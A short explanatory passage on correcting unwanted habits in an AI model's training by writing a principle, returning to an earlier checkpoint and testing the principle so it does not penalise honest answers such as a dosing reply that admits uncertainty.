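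Once a reader finds a habit, the company can write a principle against it, return to a checkpoint from before the habit spread and continue training. Before resuming training, it should test the new principle on answers that it might wrongly penalise. For example, the rule against an assistant commenting on its own response could lower the score of a dosing answer that says "I am not certain this dose is right for a child".
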